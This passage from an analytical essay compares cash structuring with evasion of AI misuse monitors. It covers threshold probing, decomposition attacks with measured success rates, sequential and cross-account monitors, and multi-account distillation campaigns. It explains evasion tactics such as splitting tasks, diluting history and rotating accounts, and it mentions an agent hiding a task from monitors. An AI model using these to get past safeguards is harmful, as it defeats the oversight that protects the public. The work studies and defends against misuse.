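The mathematical result is also modest. Ni and colleagues measure a regulator's regret, which is the extra loss from missed crimes and false alarms compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight. They show that regret under a fixed threshold grows at least in proportion to the number of periods *T*, but their upper bound for their own system contains the term *δT*(1 − *γ*)², which also grows in proportion to *T*. Here *γ* is the weight the system gives to early warnings, and *δ* is the delay before the launderer responds. With *γ* at 0.9, (1 − *γ*)² is 0.01, which slows the term's growth but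 doesn't stop it. The term also gets larger as the delay gets longer, so the bound doesn't support slowing down the evader's feedback.

### Hidden and changing thresholds

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind forecast that advanced AI agents trading with one another will probably behave like structuring depositors, staying precisely below any static threshold. For example, an agent might slow a burst of transactions to avoid triggering an automatic halt. The researchers recommend changing the safeguards over time and hiding their details from the agents, as in a financial audit.

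This is a forecast about markets that mostly don't exist yet, and the researchers ran no experiment to test it. It seems most plausible for quantities that agents can measure themselves, such as transactions per minute or money spent, which resemble cash amounts. An agent that doesn't know how a classifier scores its messages would first have to find out by trial.

A company could make the search harder by varying the threshold at random. In the invented example, suppose the company picks 0.53, 0.65 or 0.82 with equal probability each day. On average, it still flags one harmless conversation in 20 and catches three harmful ones in five, as it would with a fixed threshold of 0.65. But a harmful request that scores 0.64, which would always pass under the fixed threshold, is now flagged on one day in three on average. If a user sends one such request a day for ten days, the chance that all ten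 pass is (2/3)¹⁰, about 1.7%.

In this example, a random mix of thresholds catches as much misuse on average as a fixed threshold only because the invented numbers are convenient. With most classifiers, it would catch somewhat less than the best fixed threshold with the same false-positive rate. Changing the threshold also doesn't help catch requests that always score below 0.53.

Randomness can even help the evader if the company picks a new threshold for every request. A request that scores 0.70 would never pass under a fixed threshold of 0.65, but it would pass whenever the company picked 0.82. A user who sent it five times would have an 87% chance of getting at least one answer. To prevent this, the company has to keep the threshold the same for a while, or give the same request the same decision each time. It also needs to do more than refuse, because a user who faces no other consequence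 can come back on a day when the threshold is higher.

### Limits on retries, and signs of probing

Limiting retries is the most direct defence against a search that needs thousands of answers. If OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it can block the identifier a developer assigned to that user. It asks developers to stop blocked users from opening another account. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a small charge on each interaction between agents, partly to discourage probing, though they warn that such charges have drawbacks.

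A strict limit would also stop many honest people. At the 5.73% refusal rate that Alfano and colleagues measured on harmless security questions, someone who asks 50 of them should expect about three refusals. If the refusals are independent, more than half of these users would have at least three. The questions came from a test for mistaken refusals, so everyday security work may trigger fewer refusals. Limits also depend on linking accounts to the same person, since an evader can get more tries by using new accounts, as Sun and colleagues found.

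A company can look for signs that someone is searching for the limit, rather than only counting refusals. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes systems that compare each query with earlier ones and flag a series of near-copies. One of them compares queries only within an account, so an attacker can avoid it by using several accounts. Another, called Blacklight, compares fingerprints of queries across a global database, but the researchers evaded it with a modified version of a known attack. Both can also flag innocent queries that are alike, such as a series of stills from a security camera.

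The same problem would arise with text, because honest users also rephrase a question after a refusal. OpenAI advises people doing biological work to focus on safety and leave out unnecessary procedural details, although it warns that new wording doesn't change whether a request is allowed. A user who follows this advice may look much like one searching for the threshold.

A bank can recognise a customer who hears about the report and returns with smaller deposits, because it knows what the customer first tried to do. To do the same, an AI service would need to keep the refused request and compare it with later ones.

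### Delayed action

The closest equivalent to the SAR system would be a classifier that records suspicious requests without refusing them. The user would get an answer and learn nothing about the threshold, while the AI company reviewed the account. But a bank can accept a suspicious deposit partly because investigators may still trace or freeze the money later, whereas an AI company can't take back a dangerous answer. Pramod and colleagues make the same point about stolen data, which nobody can recall once an AI agent has sent it out of a system.

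Waiting preserves information as well as secrecy. Ni and colleagues point out that freezing an account removes it from the network that investigators are watching, so the investigators lose information about the people behind it. An AI company that immediately closes a suspicious account has the same problem.

Delayed review also requires the company to keep records of conversations, so it makes sense that OpenAI applies extra blocks to individual requests from organisations under its zero data retention arrangement, in addition to its usual account measures.

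A service can combine the two approaches by using two thresholds. In the invented example, it might refuse any request that scores 0.82 or more and silently record those between 0.53 and 0.82 for review. An evader could find the upper threshold by trial and error but would get no immediate signal at the lower one. Some harmful answers would get through before the review, so the arrangement suits only requests where one answer is unlikely to do serious damage.

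### Does secrecy harm honest users more than evaders?

Cryptographers try to design systems that stay secure even if an opponent knows everything except a secret key. By that standard, a defence is poor if it fails once people know how it works. A hidden threshold resembles a key in that a company can replace it without rebuilding the classifier. But it is a very weak key, because there may be only a few dozen values that make a practical difference, and a user with enough tries can find the right one.

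Secrecy also leaves honest people unable to understand or challenge a decision. Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, argues that regulators should require such explanations, not just permit them. Delayed action can have the same effect on users of AI. In *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complains that OpenAI cuts off developers without discussion over requests that its models had answered normally, and would prefer the model to refuse the user's request. This is one person's complaint, but it shows why replacing refusals with silent review isn't obviously better for honest customers.

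Companies can give useful explanations without revealing everything. Under the joint statement, banks may discuss the suspicious transaction but not the existence of a SAR. An AI service can similarly name the rule that a request seems to break without giving the score, the threshold or the words that raised the score. Naming the rule helps an evader a little, but it probably helps an honest user more, because the honest user can explain their purpose or ask for a review, while an evader mainly needs to know how close the request came to passing.

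Human review can also correct mistakes without publishing the threshold. If OpenAI repeatedly blocks a user's clearly harmless requests, it asks the user to send the exact safety message, the time of the request and a short description of the task. Under an earlier version of OpenAI's guidance, eligible biology researchers at approved organisations could also apply for trusted access. In that version, OpenAI warned that feedback on a single answer would not immediately remove checks on an account, so an honest user might still have to wait.

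## Splitting a forbidden task into permitted requests

Searching for a hidden threshold takes many tries, and every refusal may draw attention to the account. A user who splits a forbidden task into pieces that are each acceptable alone doesn't need to know where the threshold is, just as someone who deposits $500 at a time doesn't need to know whether the reporting limit is $10,000 or $15,000.

### What counts as decomposition

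*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the harmless example of a robotics project. If an AI service refused to help anyone build a robot, a user could still ask separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration, then combine the answers.

In the paper's notation, the user sends permitted requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ and gets answers *x*₁ to *x*ₖ. A composer *C*, which may be a person or another AI model, combines the answers into a result *z* = *C*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₖ). The attack succeeds if *z* is in the set *F* of forbidden results. The composer works outside the service, so the service never receives the finished robot design. A bank is better off because it receives the whole sum when a customer splits a deposit into smaller ones made to the same account.

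Pramod and colleagues describe the same situation from the monitor's side. In their account, a monitor that sees only the latest message estimates a probability close to 0 that the user is pursuing the harmful aim, while one that also sees the earlier conversation estimates a probability approaching 1. The second estimate is optimistic, because someone who repairs electric wheelchairs might ask all three robot questions, and even a perfect reader of the conversation could remain unsure.

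The formal condition also leaves out why the user asked separately, though splitting cash is a crime only when done for a particular purpose. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the covert-adversaries benchmark, opens with the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. These questions don't show that he divided up a request to get past a filter, because people planning almost anything ask about it bit by bit.

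### Cash adds up, answers have to fit together

Every dollar counts the same toward a bank's running total, whatever the money is for, but an AI service has no common unit for measuring how far each answer advances a task. Three answers about batteries may bring a user no closer to building a robot than one does. A single missing answer can make the others useless unless the user already knows it, which the service can't tell.

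Honest users ask for the same pieces. Suppose a service has a million users, and 1% of them ask about batteries, 1% about motors and 1% about sensors. If these interests were unrelated, only about one user would ask about all three, and that combination would be strong evidence of a forbidden purpose. But students, hobbyists and repairers ask about all three. If there are 2,000 of them, the one user with a forbidden purpose is very hard to pick out. A bank has the same problem with a restaurant that deposits $9,000 a day, but it can check whether the restaurant exists and roughly how much it sells.

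The bank's method does carry over when the pieces are amounts of money. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) uses structuring as a test case for monitoring AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions. In the test case, an attacker makes five transfers of $4,800 to one destination within 30 minutes, under a rule that any transfer of $5,000 or more needs a second person's approval. A check on each transfer passes all five. A second check, which looks for unusual changes in the agent's behaviour, also raises no alarm, because its measure reaches only about 0.002 and the alarm level is 0.085.

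Marín and Chaudhary's plan-level check catches the attack by examining the sequence for three or more transfers to the same destination that are each below the limit but together reach it. It blocks the fifth transfer, which would bring the total to $24,000, although the rule as written already matches at the third, when the total is $14,400. The rule would also match three routine payments of $1,700 to a supplier, so the system needs its additional anomaly score to distinguish such payments from an attack. Marín and Chaudhary worked through this case on paper and did not test it on real traffic.

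Another of their rules, closer to the problem of AI misuse, looks for a request to change an account's login details combined with a transfer of funds. Neither is alarming alone, and there is nothing to add up, but together they suggest that somebody is taking over the account. A rule like this works only if someone has thought of the dangerous combination beforehand. That is feasible for a payment system with a few dozen kinds of action, but much less so for a service that answers questions about everything.

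### What splitting costs the evader

Splitting $45,000 into five deposits takes only basic arithmetic and loses none of the money, but splitting a question takes some understanding of the subject and may lose part of the answer.

Brown and colleagues measured this with 50 of their hard multiple-choice biology questions, which models usually refuse. They counted an answer as correct if several strong models had agreed on it. In the main test, a weak model split each question into pieces, sent the pieces to a strong model, and used the replies to choose an answer. They compared this method with jailbreaks, which disguise or reword a forbidden request instead of dividing it.

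| Strong model | Correct when asked directly | Correct after splitting | Correct with the best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 50.6% | 18.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.0% | 46.7% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 68.8% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 82.0% | 88.7% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 81.2% | 86.1% |

Splitting helped most with GPT-5, which refused nearly everything when asked directly, and added little with o3-mini, which mostly answered direct requests. On a milder set of questions that the strong model was willing to answer, splitting gave less accurate results than asking directly, so an evader has reason to split a task only when a direct request would fail.

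A better splitter that used more pieces also raised the score against o3 from 52.0% to 68.8%. But many of the pieces were less innocent than the definition requires. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the pieces, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%. A real user who was refused that often would leave a long record of refusals that the service could notice.

The benefit of splitting a task depends on what the evader could do alone. Brown and colleagues define "misuse uplift" as the score with the strong model's help minus the weak model's score alone. When they replaced the small model with Qwen3-235B, which anyone can download, it scored 73% alone and 73% with help from GPT-5, an uplift of zero. With help from Gemini 2.5, it scored 85%. As downloadable models improve, some evaders will have less reason to use a monitored service.

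These models are now more than a year old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current services. The test probably also understates the work involved, since choosing among printed options is much easier than carrying out a project. The gains were smaller on a separate set of 15 cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of them in the first place.

Liao and colleagues ran a larger test with 600 harmful aims, each split into five questions. The eight models they tested answered about 90% of the questions without any refusal, refused 7% in part and refused 3% outright. GPT-5.2 gave the most partial refusals, on 19% of questions, but its answers still combined into comparatively useful results because a partial refusal can contain usable information. DeepSeek's model refused 11% outright, and its answers combined into less harmful results. When a question looks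 suspicious, refusing it outright seems to protect better than refusing it in part.

Within two families of models, the larger ones tended to give answers that combined into something more harmful. Liao and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a model's risk can differ from the risk already latent in its training data:

|*R* − *R*\*| ≤ √(*k*Δ/2)

Here *R* is the probability that the model's answers combine into a forbidden result, *R*\* is the same probability for the answers that the training data would imply, *k* is the number of pieces, and Δ is the model's average error on the pieces, measured as the information lost by using the model in place of the training data. With five pieces and an error of 0.01, the two risks can differ by at most √0.025, or about 16 percentage points. As a model improves, Δ shrinks and its risk has to move closer to *R*\*. The theorem doesn't show that *R*\*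 is high for any particular task, or that the risk always rises as the model improves. But if the training data contain the scattered pieces of something dangerous, a better model should supply better pieces. Cash structuring has no comparable effect, because the value of a $9,000 deposit doesn't depend on the quality of the bank.

### Judging a piece and judging a user

Researchers often rate a monitor by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of harmful cases caught against the false-positive rate. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two harmful requests score 9 and 6, and three harmless ones score 7, 3 and 2. The harmful request scores higher in five of the six harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUC of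 1.

Brown and colleagues first gave single prompts to Llama Guard 3, a ready-made misuse classifier. Its AUC was 0.71 for jailbreaks and only 0.60 for the pieces of split questions. After they trained it on a fifth of the prompts in their own test, its AUC rose to 0.89 and 0.76. This training favored the defender, who would rarely have samples of the attack in use.

They also plotted how another AI model represents the prompts internally. Jailbreaks lay near the questions that models refuse, while the pieces of split questions lay mostly near harmless questions, and splitting more finely moved them closer still. This counts against the first prediction, that evasive requests will cluster just under the classifier's threshold, because a well-made piece seems to land among ordinary requests. The plot is indirect evidence, since it doesn't show scores around a threshold that a service uses.

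The next step was to judge users by their history. A simple version of this monitor reads a user's last few dozen requests. It worked when about half the requests were harmful, but failed when the user sent many innocent ones in between, because these pushed the harmful ones out of the range it read. A bank's daily total has a similar weakness because it resets overnight, but the depositor has to wait for the next business day. An AI user can replace everything the monitor reads in an afternoon by sending trivial questions, which cost almost nothing.

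Brown and colleagues' better version keeps the 30 most suspicious requests from the user's history, however old, and has an AI model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the smaller Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so some of the benefit depends on how well the judge connects the requests.

This monitor's performance dropped much less when harmful requests were rare. But at settings that caught 90% of misuse, only 13% to 19% of its flags were correct, depending on how heavily the user diluted the harmful requests. It also depends on the pieces looking at least slightly worse than the user's other requests. Someone whose honest work involves alarming questions, such as a security researcher, could fill all 30 places with those questions.

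### Monitors that follow the conversation

A sequential monitor is an AI model that rereads the conversation at each new message and estimates whether the requests so far serve a harmful aim. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested such monitors in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. They also built DecomposedHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for AI agents split into steps that looked harmless. People then checked the steps. According to Pramod and colleagues, even cheap models worked well as monitors in Chen and colleagues' tests, though inserting random harmless steps between the others made the harmful task harder to recognise.

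For their own benchmark, Pramod and colleagues took 582 harmful and 583 harmless series of requests from DecomposedHarm. A typical harmful series had seven requests. An AI model, Gemma 4, wrote the agent's side of each conversation and made up the results of the agent's actions, so no real system was involved. The full benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. In some, the agent refuses partway through. Others test a different attack, in which the agent finds a malicious instruction in something it reads.

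They tested 17 monitor set-ups and checked whether and when each one first raised a flag. A flag counts as well timed if it falls inside the harm window, which runs from the agent's first commitment to a harmful action until it carries out the final goal. In one transcript of 72 messages, the agent drafts a deceptive email early on, commits at message 25 to sending it, and sends stolen financial data to the attacker at message 68. The window is therefore messages 25 to 68, so a flag on the draft would be too early and one at message 71 too late.

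These are the results for four of the set-ups on split tasks, with Gemma 4 as the monitor and a false-positive rate of at most 10%:

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The aim of all requests so far | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
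| Suspicious quotations that another step picks out | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

These results fit the second prediction, that monitors will start adding up activity over time. Memory raised the share of misuse caught from 78% to as much as 96%. The AUC also improved by 0.03 to 0.09 on all nine models tested with both of the first two set-ups.

The 78% is surprising, because a monitor that sees one message at a time should do little better than guess if every piece is harmless on its own. But in 60% of the transcripts with a labelled harm window, the agent did something harmful before it reached the final goal, such as logging in with a stolen password. Gemma 4 also knew the final goal when it wrote the agent's side, and sometimes acted on it too soon. Many of these cases are therefore like making four deposits of $9,000 and one of $12,000. The monitors without memory would probably do much worse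 against more careful splitting, and the others might too.

The poor timing comes almost entirely from early flags. The researchers inspected 21 of them and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting the deceptive email, two were on steps that already seemed harmful, and one was plainly a mistake. An early flag is useful if it starts a quiet review, as at a bank. It is more of a problem if it blocks the user, who may only have asked for a draft.

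The timing figures are also inflated, because the researchers picked the best threshold after seeing the results. With a threshold fixed beforehand, the share of well-timed first flags fell from 50% to 38% for the monitor that uses quotations, from 43% to 21% for the one that judges actions, and to 4% for the one that judges the aim of all requests.

The 10% ceiling on false positives is also lenient. When the researchers lowered it to 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack had no usable threshold, because too many harmless transcripts had received the highest scores.

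The monitor that judges the aim of all requests also rated the agent's own refusals as suspicious, with scores between 8 and 9.3 out of 10 on most models, apparently because a message that declines to help with fraud mentions fraud. It flagged at least 82% of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. These flags take up reviewers' time with attempts that have already failed, though they are not unreasonable, since the user did ask for something harmful and banks also report customers who cancel a suspicious deposit.

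Rereading everything also costs money. In a conversation of 30 equally long messages, a monitor that reads each message once reads 30 in total, while one that rereads the conversation at every new message reads 1 + 2 + … + 30, or 465. The activation-based classifier that Alfano and colleagues built can also follow long sessions. Recorded attacks succeeded unflagged for 77 of 88 kinds of misuse before monitoring, and for 16 with the classifier. The attacks weren't specifically split tasks, so the result is better evidence that monitoring long sessions is practical than that it defeats splitting.

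Nobody in the benchmark was trying to evade the monitors. Pramod and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't show how well a monitor would work against an opponent who adapts. Someone who splits up a task and knows about sequential monitors would presumably start a new conversation.

### Finding the pieces in separate conversations

A monitor that checks only the current conversation has no access to the battery question once the user opens a new chat to ask about motors. The service may still have both questions under the same account, but it has to find them among hundreds of other requests. An ordinary search for text similar to the battery question won't help much, because it finds other questions about batteries rather than the one about motors.

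Liao and colleagues trained a small model to find requests that serve the same hidden aim even when their topics differ. A classifier then judges the new request together with the related ones the model found. The model was better at finding related requests than much larger general-purpose models, and every classifier they tried caught more harmful requests with it than with the other trained search models. A bank hardly needs this search step for cash, since every deposit into an account counts toward the total.

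Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland (2026) in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a piece of software. Monitors that were just given more history missed the task, and the only one that caught it kept track of mounting suspicion. Its record of suspicion is probably the nearest equivalent of a bank's running total, although it adds up guesses rather than dollars.

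Memory also helps when the pieces come from several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), a monitor that compared conversations across accounts caught 65.8% of misuse, while the best ordinary monitor caught 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.47%.

### Splitting in real campaigns

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a cyber espionage campaign in which attackers used its AI model to carry out intrusions. According to Brown and colleagues' summary of Anthropic's report, the attackers split multi-stage intrusions into many requests that each looked plausible in isolation, and kept track of context across sessions. Anthropic responded partly by identifying and banning the accounts involved.

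The case is good evidence that capable attackers use decomposition outside the laboratory, and that a company can counter it with account-level action. It is weaker evidence about how well monitoring works, since a company can report only the campaigns it notices. Anthropic also didn't say how the attackers divided the work among accounts, so it is unclear from this case whether evaders need the AI equivalent of smurfs.

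An earlier case is harder to detect by reading requests. In February 2025 OpenAI described people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used AI models at each step of recruitment, including to write cover letters and answer interview questions. An impostor's cover letter reads like any other applicant's, and even all of one applicant's requests together might look like an ordinary job search. The service would detect the fraud only if it noticed the same person applying under several names.

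## Spreading the pieces over many people or accounts

A monitor that stores every request still has to identify which ones came from the same person. Brown and colleagues built their monitors on the assumption that a user keeps one account, though they acknowledge that attackers may rotate accounts. Banks faced this problem when launderers began to recruit smurfs, people who make deposits for them. It may be worse for AI services, because opening another account takes much less effort than recruiting another person.

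### Why adding up fails

Suppose an AI service gets the robot questions about batteries, motors and sensors from three new accounts. They may have come from three strangers, none of whom has all the answers, or from one person who opened all three accounts and is combining the answers. The service's records could be identical in both cases.

Sun and colleagues prove that any monitor relying on those records must then treat both cases alike. Using a better classifier or studying the model's answers or internal activations doesn't help, because a calculation on identical records gives identical results. To tell the cases apart, the service needs more information, such as proof that one person controls two of the accounts.

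Sun and colleagues call requests that the service can connect with one another a "linkable group", and whoever ends up holding the combined answers an "access coalition". One coalition can use many groups, so a total for each account misses some attackers. A group can also contain several coalitions, such as people who share a subscription but never compare answers, so the total may also wrongly flag some honest people.

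A bank that takes $9,000 from each of three seemingly unconnected people may also miss the link between the deposits, but it may be able to detect the scheme later. A launderer who wants to spend the money as one sum has to recombine it, and transfers between accounts leave records. Someone who splits a task across several AI accounts can combine the answers on a private computer, where no service keeps a record.

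### What another identity costs

A US bank must identify a customer before it opens an account. A launderer who wants fifty account holders therefore needs fifty people willing to show identification, or else forged or stolen papers. Using couriers to pay cash into other people's accounts avoids some of these checks, especially at the large banks that don't record who carried in less than $10,000. But every courier still has to travel to a branch, usually wants to be paid, and can be caught and questioned. Tobon-Builes and a companion, for example, had to go from bank to bank.

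An AI account may need little more than an email address and a way to pay, and one person can run thousands of accounts with software. If the service closes one, the registered customer may turn out not to exist, which leaves investigators with nobody to question. People can also buy access to accounts that resellers already control.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, provides the best evidence of how easy it has become to get accounts on AI services. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. But Anthropic forbids using its model, Claude, to train a competing model without permission, and it does not sell access to Claude in China.

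### The campaigns that Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company accused | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, metadata leading to particular researchers |
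| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, computer vision | Metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted the company's product plans |

Anthropic also compared IP addresses, and in some cases other companies confirmed that they had seen the same actors. Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

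The companies got around the ban on sales to China through commercial proxy services, which resell access to American models. These services spread traffic over Anthropic's service and outside cloud platforms, and replaced each banned account with a new one. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It also mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the pattern harder to see.

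Individual requests often looked harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which any business might send. The prompt became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

This is the closest known parallel to smurfing on AI services, and it supports the third prediction, that evaders will spread their activity over many identities. The support is only partial because the accounts had other uses. They gave the companies access to a product they weren't allowed to buy, and Anthropic thinks DeepSeek spread its traffic partly for speed and reliability. The evidence doesn't show that the companies were trying to defeat a monitor that added up requests for one harmful task.

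Distillation is also more like cash laundering than most AI misuse is. Each good answer adds to the training data, so a distiller wants as many as possible, just as a launderer wants to deposit as much cash as possible. The resulting volume exposed the campaigns. They made sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, or about 670 per account, and Moonshot, which used only hundreds of accounts, must have averaged thousands.

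A small harmful task leaves no such trail. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the forbidden programming tasks in the main set needed about four pieces each. Four accounts could send one request each and then stop, leaving no volume, repetition or coordinated timing to notice. The exchanges Anthropic counted would be enough for about four million such tasks.

Even distillation can take fairly few queries. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and built 10,750 training examples from them. At the average rate per account in Anthropic's figures, eight accounts could have collected 5,000 answers. Google's reported case, which Lawfare puts at 100,000 queries, was also far smaller than Anthropic's total.

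Anthropic responded with classifiers to detect distillation requests and tools to detect coordinated accounts. It shared technical signs of the campaigns with other companies and the authorities, and began working on ways to make its models' answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for ordinary customers. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes people had most often used to set up fraudulent accounts.

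These measures don't seem to have made accounts scarce. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, or roughly 850 each. A campaign of that size was still possible three months after Anthropic announced its countermeasures, though the rise since February may partly reflect better detection.

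### The September advisory and the replies

In September 2026, a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) repeated the accusations and added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named. The US agencies say the six companies took billions of tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) from American models, beginning in late 2024 at the latest and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

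The advisory describes a developed market for access. Proxies known as "transfer stations" get around regional restrictions, and some resellers automatically hide information about the user. Companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. When a provider blocks one route, software switches to another.

Some of the signs that the agencies recommend watching for can be checked without interpreting what a request means. For example, an account may use far more than its subscription would normally support, reach its maximum usage as soon as it opens, or send as much traffic as a large business. These signs are well suited to detecting distillation, but none would reveal four accounts that each ask one question.

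The agencies also advise companies that suspect distillation to alter their answers subtly, making them less useful as training data. Subtle changes don't give the immediate feedback that a refusal does. They could also leave an honest customer with worse answers and no idea why, which is arguably more harmful than a refusal, because a refused customer at least knows to look elsewhere. The accused companies apparently expect this tactic, since the agencies say those companies check the quality of the data they collect for signs of it.

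None of the three companies Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Moonshot was accused again in July, when the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that it had drawn on Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, pointed out that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. His reply is quoted in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a Chinese financial news report from 华尔街见闻. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers also objected that there was no evidence for the claim, and that some credited K3's technical innovations.

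China's commerce ministry called the advisory's accusations groundless and without legal basis. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson describes distillation as a common, neutral technique and says some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. This responds to the complaint about distillation, but the statement does not mention the complaint about accounts.

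Distillation is not illegal in itself, as AsiaOne notes. In talks in July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitment. A US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, including better engineering and data.

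The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1, so either the dates or the list must be partly wrong. Anthropic's account also calls for caution, because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China. Still, its account of the networks is specific, and the agencies describe the same kind of market. The evidence that people buy and sell AI accounts in bulk is stronger than the evidence about how much each campaign contributed to a particular company's model.

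### The best a monitor can do without linkage

Anthropic could connect many accounts because the accounts shared payment methods, infrastructure or timing. Sun and colleagues ask how well a service can detect an attacker who leaves no such links.

The researchers began with about 500 invented cybersecurity programming tasks and ran the code only in an isolated test environment. A task qualified only if two commercial models refused it outright and the attacker's own weaker model couldn't complete it alone. The service also had to answer each piece when asked separately, and the combined answers had to pass a test of the whole task. Of the 491 tasks that went through the final procedure, 262 qualified.

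For each piece, AI models wrote harmless requests for the same function in other settings. Sun and colleagues kept a request only if its answer passed the same tests as the answer to the attacker's request. The main set has 91 tasks, split into 365 pieces, and 11,393 matched harmless requests. Even when a monitor identifies what such a request is for, that may not reveal whether someone will combine the answer with others.

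Their first theorem gives the limit for an attacker who asks for each piece once and doesn't adapt:

attack success = 1 − *B*/*D*

*B* is the average number of matched harmless requests that the service is willing to block, and *D* is the number it must block to stop every task. When *B* reaches *D*, the success rate falls to zero. The formula gives the success rate for the task that the service guards against least well.

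Suppose one forbidden task needs two pieces, one that 10 harmless users also request and another that 30 request. A second task needs two pieces that 20 and 50 harmless users request. A task fails if any one of its pieces is blocked, so the service blocks the fewest harmless users by refusing everybody the 10-user piece and the 20-user piece, which makes *D* equal to 10 + 20 = 30. If the service will block only 15 harmless requests on average, it can toss a coin once, blocking both pieces for everybody on heads and nothing on tails. Each attack then succeeds half the time, which is 1 − 15/30.

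Under the theorem's assumptions, no other rule does better. The attacker's request looks like the harmless ones, so a rule that blocks it half the time also blocks each of them half the time.

In the main set, *D* is 1,998. Blocking 1% of the 11,393 harmless requests means blocking about 114, so attack success is still 1 − 114/1,998, or about 94%. To stop every task, the service would have to block 17.5% of the harmless requests. With ten times as many harmless requests, *B* and *D* would both be ten times larger, and these percentages would stay the same.

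If a company didn't insist on guarding against all tasks equally, it could focus on those it can disrupt while blocking the fewest harmless requests. It could then stop a quarter of the tasks while blocking 2.23% of harmless requests. Attackers attempting the other tasks would be unaffected.

Misuse is much easier to stop if harmless users are recognisable and keep coming back. Suppose a robotics company's engineers have asked about motors from the same accounts for months, while the attacker's question comes from a new account. The service can pick one necessary piece of each task and refuse it to new accounts. In Sun and colleagues' data, a rule like this stopped all single-attempt attacks while blocking only about 0.8% of the harmless requests.

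Most services probably have a mixture of regular customers and newcomers. Sun and colleagues simulated many ways of dividing the harmless requests among accounts. When at most 1% of harmless requests could be blocked, attacks typically still succeeded 80% of the time against a rule targeting unfamiliar accounts, although the rate ranged from 36% to 91% in the middle 90% of cases. Retries remove most of the rule's benefit even in favourable cases, because an attacker who can keep asking will usually get through a monitor that is allowed to block harmless users only rarely.

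### Ten policies and one missing fact

Sun and colleagues then tested ten policies, including one with no defence. They set each adjustable policy's threshold beforehand, aiming to block at most 1% of matched harmless requests and 0.5% of ordinary, unrelated ones. The last two columns of the table cover 23 tasks from families that were not used to train any of the defences. All figures are for a single attempt.

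| Policy | Attacks that succeed | Harmless matches blocked | Attacks that succeed, unfamiliar tasks | Harmless matches blocked, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Classifier based on wording | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
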